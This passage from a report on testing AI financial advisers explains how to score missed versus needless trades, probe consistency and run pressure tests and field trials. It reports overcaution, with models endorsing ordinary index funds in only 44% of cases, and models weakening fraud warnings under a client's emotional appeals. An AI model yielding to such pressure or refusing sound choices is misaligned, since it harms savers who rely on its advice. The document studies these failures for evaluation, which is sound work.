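| Has all her savings in a share fund and reads that the market fell 10% this month | She has lost her job and must live on the fund | Her job and plans are unchanged |

In the third pair, switching saves $7,000 over five years in the first version but only $250 in the second, which is less than the $400 cost of switching. The two funds that Greubel and colleagues designed make another good pair, because their ranking doesn't depend on the market. A client who holds Fund B should put new money in Fund A if she invests 60 units a period, but should keep putting it in Fund B if she invests 75.

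Every prompt should end with the same neutral question, such as "Is there anything I should change?" A question like "Which fund should I buy?" rules out "no change", which is the right answer in half the cases. The tester also asks the adviser to state in its last line either "no change" or exactly what to change. If the adviser asks for more information first, the tester supplies it from a script and scores the final answer. An adviser that tells the saver with 30 years ahead of her to put her $20,000 into one company's shares makes both errors, because it misses the useful change and recommends a poor one.

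The fixed last line lets a person or a simple program do the scoring. Having another model grade the whole reply is riskier. *BiasScope* (2026), a study of models as judges, lists "action bias" among the biases that can affect them. This is a preference for specific, actionable advice even when caution is better. A judge with that bias would mark down a correct recommendation to hold.

The test should give no points for disclaimers, since nearly all of the costly, concentrated portfolios in Winder and colleagues' study came with one. An assistant can warn that its reply isn't financial advice and still recommend a pointless swap.

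### Counting the two errors separately

Suppose a tester gives three advisers 100 cases that need action and 100 that don't. The figures are invented for illustration. The last two columns show the total losses across all 200 accounts, in percentage points, when a needless action costs 1% of the account.

| Adviser | Acts when needed | Acts when not needed | Missed actions | Needless actions | Loss if a missed action costs 1% | Loss if a missed action costs 3% |
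|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 95 | 285 |
| C | 75 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 35 | 85 |

If both errors cost 1%, C does best and B, which rarely recommends anything, does worst. If a missed action costs 3% and a needless one still costs 1%, A overtakes C despite its 40 needless recommendations. A and C tie when a missed action costs twice as much as a needless one, because A makes 15 fewer missed actions than C and 30 more needless ones.

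The mix of cases matters as much as the costs. Half the cases in this test need action, but most months in a real client's life do not. If *p* is the share of cases that need action, the average loss per case is

*p* × missed rate × cost of a missed action + (1 − *p*) × needless rate × cost of a needless action

With *p* at 10% and both costs at 1%, A loses 0.37% per case, C loses 0.115%, and B, which previously came last, now comes first with a loss of 0.095%. A tester should therefore publish the two rates, so that readers can apply their own mix and costs, and treat any single score as the result of just one possible choice of mix and costs.

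Real costs also vary from case to case. Leaving $5,000 of card debt unpaid while the money earns 4% costs $800 a year until someone notices, while a needless swap between two large funds might cost a few dollars once. Calculating the cost of each error in dollars is more accurate than assigning a flat percentage.

Totals can mislead in the same way as a single score. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o recommended intervening with 73.5% of students, while the reference policy called for intervening with only 29.9%. Even if the model picked every student who needed help, it also picked at least 62% of those who didn't. But if the model had recommended intervening with 29.9% of students, the totals would have matched even if it had picked all the wrong ones.

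Models lean towards action in some settings and towards inaction in others. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested whether six models knew when to use a software tool. The models were accurate when a tool was needed and much less so when none was. *OMIT the Action* (2026) reports earlier work on moral dilemmas, which found that models favour harmful omissions over equally harmful actions more strongly than people do. Neither result is about investing, so a tester has no good reason to check for only one of these errors. Shi and colleagues also reduced needless tool use by adjusting the models' internal activity, with almost no loss of accuracy where a tool was needed, so correcting one error did not cause the other, at least in that task.

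A hundred cases of each kind is enough to distinguish A from C, but not to certify B. An adviser with no needless actions in 100 cases could have a true rate of about 3%, the upper end of the usual 95% interval. That rate is tolerable for someone who asks twice a year. But at that rate, a trading agent that checked the market on all 252 trading days would make seven or eight needless trades a year, so an agent needs a much longer test. The tester should run the agent in a practice account and count the orders it places as well as what it recommends.

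### Asking the same client twice

If each of C's answers independently has a 10% chance of being a needless recommendation, a client who asks every month has a 72% chance of getting at least one in a year (1 − 0.9¹²). But if C always gives them to the same ten clients out of 100, none of the other 90 ever gets one. Testers can tell which is happening by asking each client's question several times.

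In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran an audit of this kind, sending 77,014 requests to seven models. They repeated the client's answer to a question about risk, because people answer such questions inconsistently. For the Survey of Consumer Finances, the US government asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers. Among the 3,712 households in which the same person replied both times, 41% changed their answer. In a smaller study in Basel and Berlin, 36% of people changed their answer by two or more points on a scale from 0 to 10 within about six months.

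The researchers wrote profiles of 800 of the American households, giving age, education, income, net worth and financial assets as of 2007. Each model recommended a percentage to hold in shares twice for every household, once with the household's 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer, while the rest of the profile stayed the same. The models included Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

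The recommended percentage changed by 10.5 to 16.3 points on average, depending on the model, and by 24 to 35 points among households whose answer had changed. When Bakshi and colleagues sent an identical prompt twice, the percentage changed by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of the difference. Three rewordings of the prompt, including one that told the model to act in the client's best interest, had little effect. A client with $100,000 who followed both recommendations would move more than $10,000 in or out of shares on average, even though her recorded finances were the same.

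Younger clients got the least stable advice. The average swing was 20.4 points for households under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models' advice also shifted more when they did. Poorer households saw larger swings than richer ones, but that gap mostly disappeared once the researchers allowed for age, income and education.

### How far an answer should move the advice

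Some of this movement is justified, since a client who has become more cautious should get more cautious advice. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much was justified with a formula from classical test theory, which treats each answer as a person's real attitude plus random noise. The reliability of the answer, *ρ*, is the share of its variation that comes from real attitude. They estimated *ρ* from the correlation between the two answers, which was 0.47.

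The other facts in the profile predict part of the attitude too. In these households they accounted for 21% of the variation in answers (*R*² = 0.21). If *x* is the client's answer and *m* is the answer her other facts would predict, the best estimate of her attitude is

*m* + *λ*(*x* − *m*), where *λ* = (*ρ* − *R*²) ÷ (1 − *R*²) = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

The facts account for 0.21 of the variation. Of the remaining 0.79, only 0.26, or about a third, is real attitude. So when a client's answer to the four-level question moves by one level, the adviser should treat her attitude as having moved by a third of a level. A model that would raise the allocation to shares by 27 points for a perfectly reliable one-level change should raise it by only 9 points for this client.

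The researchers told each model that almost everyone repeats the same answer years later, to see how it would treat a reliable answer. Five of the seven models responded about as strongly without this note as with it, while the two Claude models responded somewhat less strongly without it. Against this benchmark, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times too far.

That multiple is much less certain than the swing. It assumes that a model's response to the note shows how it really links attitude to advice, which the researchers say they cannot verify. The American answers were also given before and after the 2008 financial crisis, so some of the changes were probably genuine. With a reliability of 0.68, the multiple falls to between 1.4 and 1.8. At 0.8, which is higher than any single-question retest the researchers know of, six models still exceed the benchmark by 30–50%, but Claude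 Sonnet 5.5 is statistically indistinguishable from it. The benchmark also only compares a model with its own way of turning attitude into advice, which may be wrong.

The researchers also tried to steady the advice and found that reducing one error could increase the other. Warning the models that the answer was unreliable shrank the swing in most of them, but it also pushed clients towards a middling portfolio. People who had refused any risk got an average of 22% in shares, up from 4%. Asking the client about the change worked better. In a scripted test, a client's answer moved by one level, the adviser asked about it, and the client said either that she had picked the wrong statement or that she meant the change. The question cut the unwanted swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 without weakening the response to deliberate changes, while the warning left an unwanted swing of 17.8 points and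 roughly halved the response to deliberate changes. Real clients will reply less clearly than a script, so the result for asking is a best case.

The main audit and its checks cost about $98 in fees, so a provider would struggle to argue that such testing is too expensive. The audit doesn't yet measure restraint, because its models recommended portfolios from scratch and were never tested on whether they would change an existing one. To measure restraint, a tester can add the client's current holdings and a "no change" option, then ask again with a different date, a new headline or a reworded question. Any switch from "no change" to a trade is then a needless action.

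### A client who wants excitement

Most people who are tempted to trade don't ask once and accept the answer, so a pressure test has the client keep pushing. The first client doesn't need to change anything. She might be a 35-year-old with her whole pension in a low-cost global fund. After the adviser's first reply, she says that her portfolio bores her. Over the next few messages, she adds that a friend has doubled his money in a chip company, that she has done her research, and that she wants to buy tonight. The tester records whether and when the adviser recommends the trade, and how much money it suggests investing. A second client pushes just as hard for a change she does need, such as paying off a credit card balance, so that an adviser can't pass by refusing everyone.

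The tester has to decide beforehand how to score a compromise. Suppose the adviser suggests putting 2% of the investor's savings into the chip company and tells her to expect no extra return for the added risk. She might reasonably risk that much for entertainment, so it would be harsh to score the suggestion the same as a 40% stake. Recording the suggested percentage is better than forcing a yes or no.

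The script should include an emotional appeal late in the conversation. In Powdthavee's fraud experiment, it made little difference at the first push whether the investor expressed enthusiasm, claimed to have done research or cited other buyers. At the second push, a direct challenge strengthened the models' warnings, while an appeal based on emotional commitment weakened them. The second client is necessary because some of what looks like firmness may be a general reluctance to endorse anything. In the same experiment, the models endorsed ordinary low-risk investments, such as an S&P 500 index fund, in only 44% of cases, compared with 78% for the human participants.

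An adviser can also do harm without recommending the trade. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, had people talk to a chatbot about a financial misconception they held. A chatbot instructed to correct the misconception reduced belief in it by about 49 points on a scale from −100 to 100, relative to a group that did an unrelated task. With a chatbot instructed only to discuss the misconception, average belief hardly changed, but 27.6% of people became more convinced, against 10.8% in the comparison group. One likely reason is that the model was inconsistent. When Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the same misconception five times, it sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed. The study measured beliefs, not trades, but it suggests asking the client at the end of the conversation what she now intends to do, because an adviser that only explores the case for the chip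 company might leave her keener to buy.

The client's satisfaction can't be used to score restraint, because she came for a trade and a good adviser will disappoint her. In Takayanagi and colleagues' study, participants were more willing to return to one adviser even though its advice was no better than another's. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) warns that clicks, time spent and revenue tied to trading volume can favour activity over suitability, and recommends keeping engagement measures separate from the goals of the advice.

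### What existing benchmarks reward

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 score financial advice, but they weren't designed to measure restraint. The closest, *ShiJianBench* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), simulates investors in the Chinese fund market from 2021 to 2026. Each simulated investor goes through the same market twice, once with the adviser and once without, and can buy, sell, hold or ask for advice. The difference between the two runs is the adviser's effect. The researchers tuned the simulated investors to match aggregate data on 7,199 real ones.

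The total score is weighted 70% on the investor's returns and largest losses, 20% on business value and 10% on the quality of the replies. Good advice to hold can raise the first part by preventing a harmful trade, but it is less likely to raise the other two. Business value measures whether investors stay, deposit more, are satisfied and make trades that match the advice. In the quality score, telling a client to "just hold", with no limits or triggers, typically earns zero for accuracy if the client asked for a concrete plan.

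That rule is reasonable for a client who needs a plan, but it can reward activity. In Gong and colleagues' example of an answer that earns full marks, a cautious client wants more cash but worries that prices will rise after she sells. The adviser tells her to cut her investments from 65% to 40% of her money, then to 30% if there are "two consecutive negative days". If a market is as likely to fall as to rise each day, two falls in a row will occur within six trading days on average, so ordinary noise would soon trigger the second sale.

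A score that combines investor outcomes with business value can hide which adviser serves investors best. DeepSeek V4 came first overall, with 63.0 points, ahead of a simple set of personalised rules with 61.1. On investor outcomes alone, the rules scored higher, by 64.9 to 64.1. Two models trained for finance had the highest scores for business value and the lowest for investor outcomes, below even a baseline that gave neutral information and no recommendations. The differences in business value were small, but a provider that chose on business value alone would pick the advisers that served investors worst.

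In the *Conv-FinRe* benchmark, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) had models rank ten shares for each of ten users at 23 points in time. The users could only decide what to buy, so a model could not recommend holding or buying nothing. Unlike most recommendation tests, the benchmark separately scores whether the model predicts what the user will choose and whether the choice suits the user's tolerance for risk. Llama3-XuanYuan3, a finance model, ranked the user's actual choice first 54% of the time. GPT-5.2 did so only 29% of the time but ranked the shares slightly better for suitability.

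Even that measure favours short-term trading, because it scores each share on its return, volatility and largest fall over the previous seven days. A week's return is very little help in deciding what a long-term saver should own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the suitability ranking often coincides with a ranking by recent gains.

Other tests score the client's profile more than the decision to trade. Ross and Lo measured which details drive an allocation. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) measured the models' own default attitudes to risk and found GPT's the most variable and Gemini's notably consistent. Both tests could reveal unsuitable advice, but neither checks whether a client who already has a sensible portfolio should leave it alone, and neither gives credit for a correct recommendation to hold.

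### Trials with real accounts

Testing an adviser's recommendations does not show what clients do with them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio from an AI model and could revise their choice. Some 81% revised it, and those who moved towards the advice typically went about halfway. The final portfolios reflected 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. The aggressive advice led people to take more risk, but the choice of advice made no detectable difference to their expected return per unit of risk.

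Everyone in that experiment received advice, so it can't show how many people would have revised their portfolio just because someone invited them to look at it again. A test of restraint should include a group that gets the invitation without the advice, since the invitation itself may cause needless changes.

Field evidence is still thin. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) studied only 137 real customers of a savings bank, according to HEC Paris, and measured how closely they followed the advice. An adviser that recommended needless trades persuasively would do well on that measure. A Canadian trial due to end on 31 December 2026, registered as *Leveraging Technology to Enhance Access to Financial Advice*, will compare financial planners with and without an AI tool. It will also study consumers' decisions, but its planners are advising hypothetical clients.

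A better trial would use the staggered rollout suggested earlier for Robinhood's agents, with randomly chosen customers getting the assistant a year before the rest. The researchers would compare all the accounts of everyone offered the assistant, whether or not they used it, with all those of everyone who had to wait. The main outcomes would be turnover, total costs and tax. They should also include idle cash, expensive debt and diversification, because a customer who never trades but carries credit card debt at 20% interest would look perfect on the first three. The benchmark should be the customers who waited, because FINRA's warning levels are far too high to serve as a pass mark.

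The researchers could learn very little from a few months of returns. Suppose an overactive adviser costs clients 1.5% a year, and luck typically moves their results by about 10 points a year relative to an index fund. After three months, the cost is about 0.4 points and luck typically moves results by about 5, so 47% of these clients would be ahead of the fund. Nearly a third would still be ahead after ten years, so a provider could always find satisfied customers to feature in an advertisement.

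Costs are much easier to measure than returns. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a trial needs roughly

people in each group ≈ 16 × (spread between people ÷ difference)²

If the assistant raises costs by 0.5 points a year, and returns vary between people by 15 points, a trial that compares returns needs about 14,400 people in each group. A trial that compares costs needs only 64 people in each group if costs vary by 1 point. Many brokers could run the cost trial with the customers who join in a single day.

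For effects that take too long to appear in any trial, a life-cycle simulation like that of Choukhmane and colleagues can compare decades of advice with the best plan for the same pay and market shocks. When an adviser justifies a trade with a market forecast, the researchers can record its stated probability and calculate the Brier score once the outcome is known. The obvious comparison for a trading agent is buy-and-hold. The provider should repeat the cheaper tests whenever it changes the model or its instructions, since one rewritten prompt at Mezzi nearly doubled the rate of buy recommendations within weeks.
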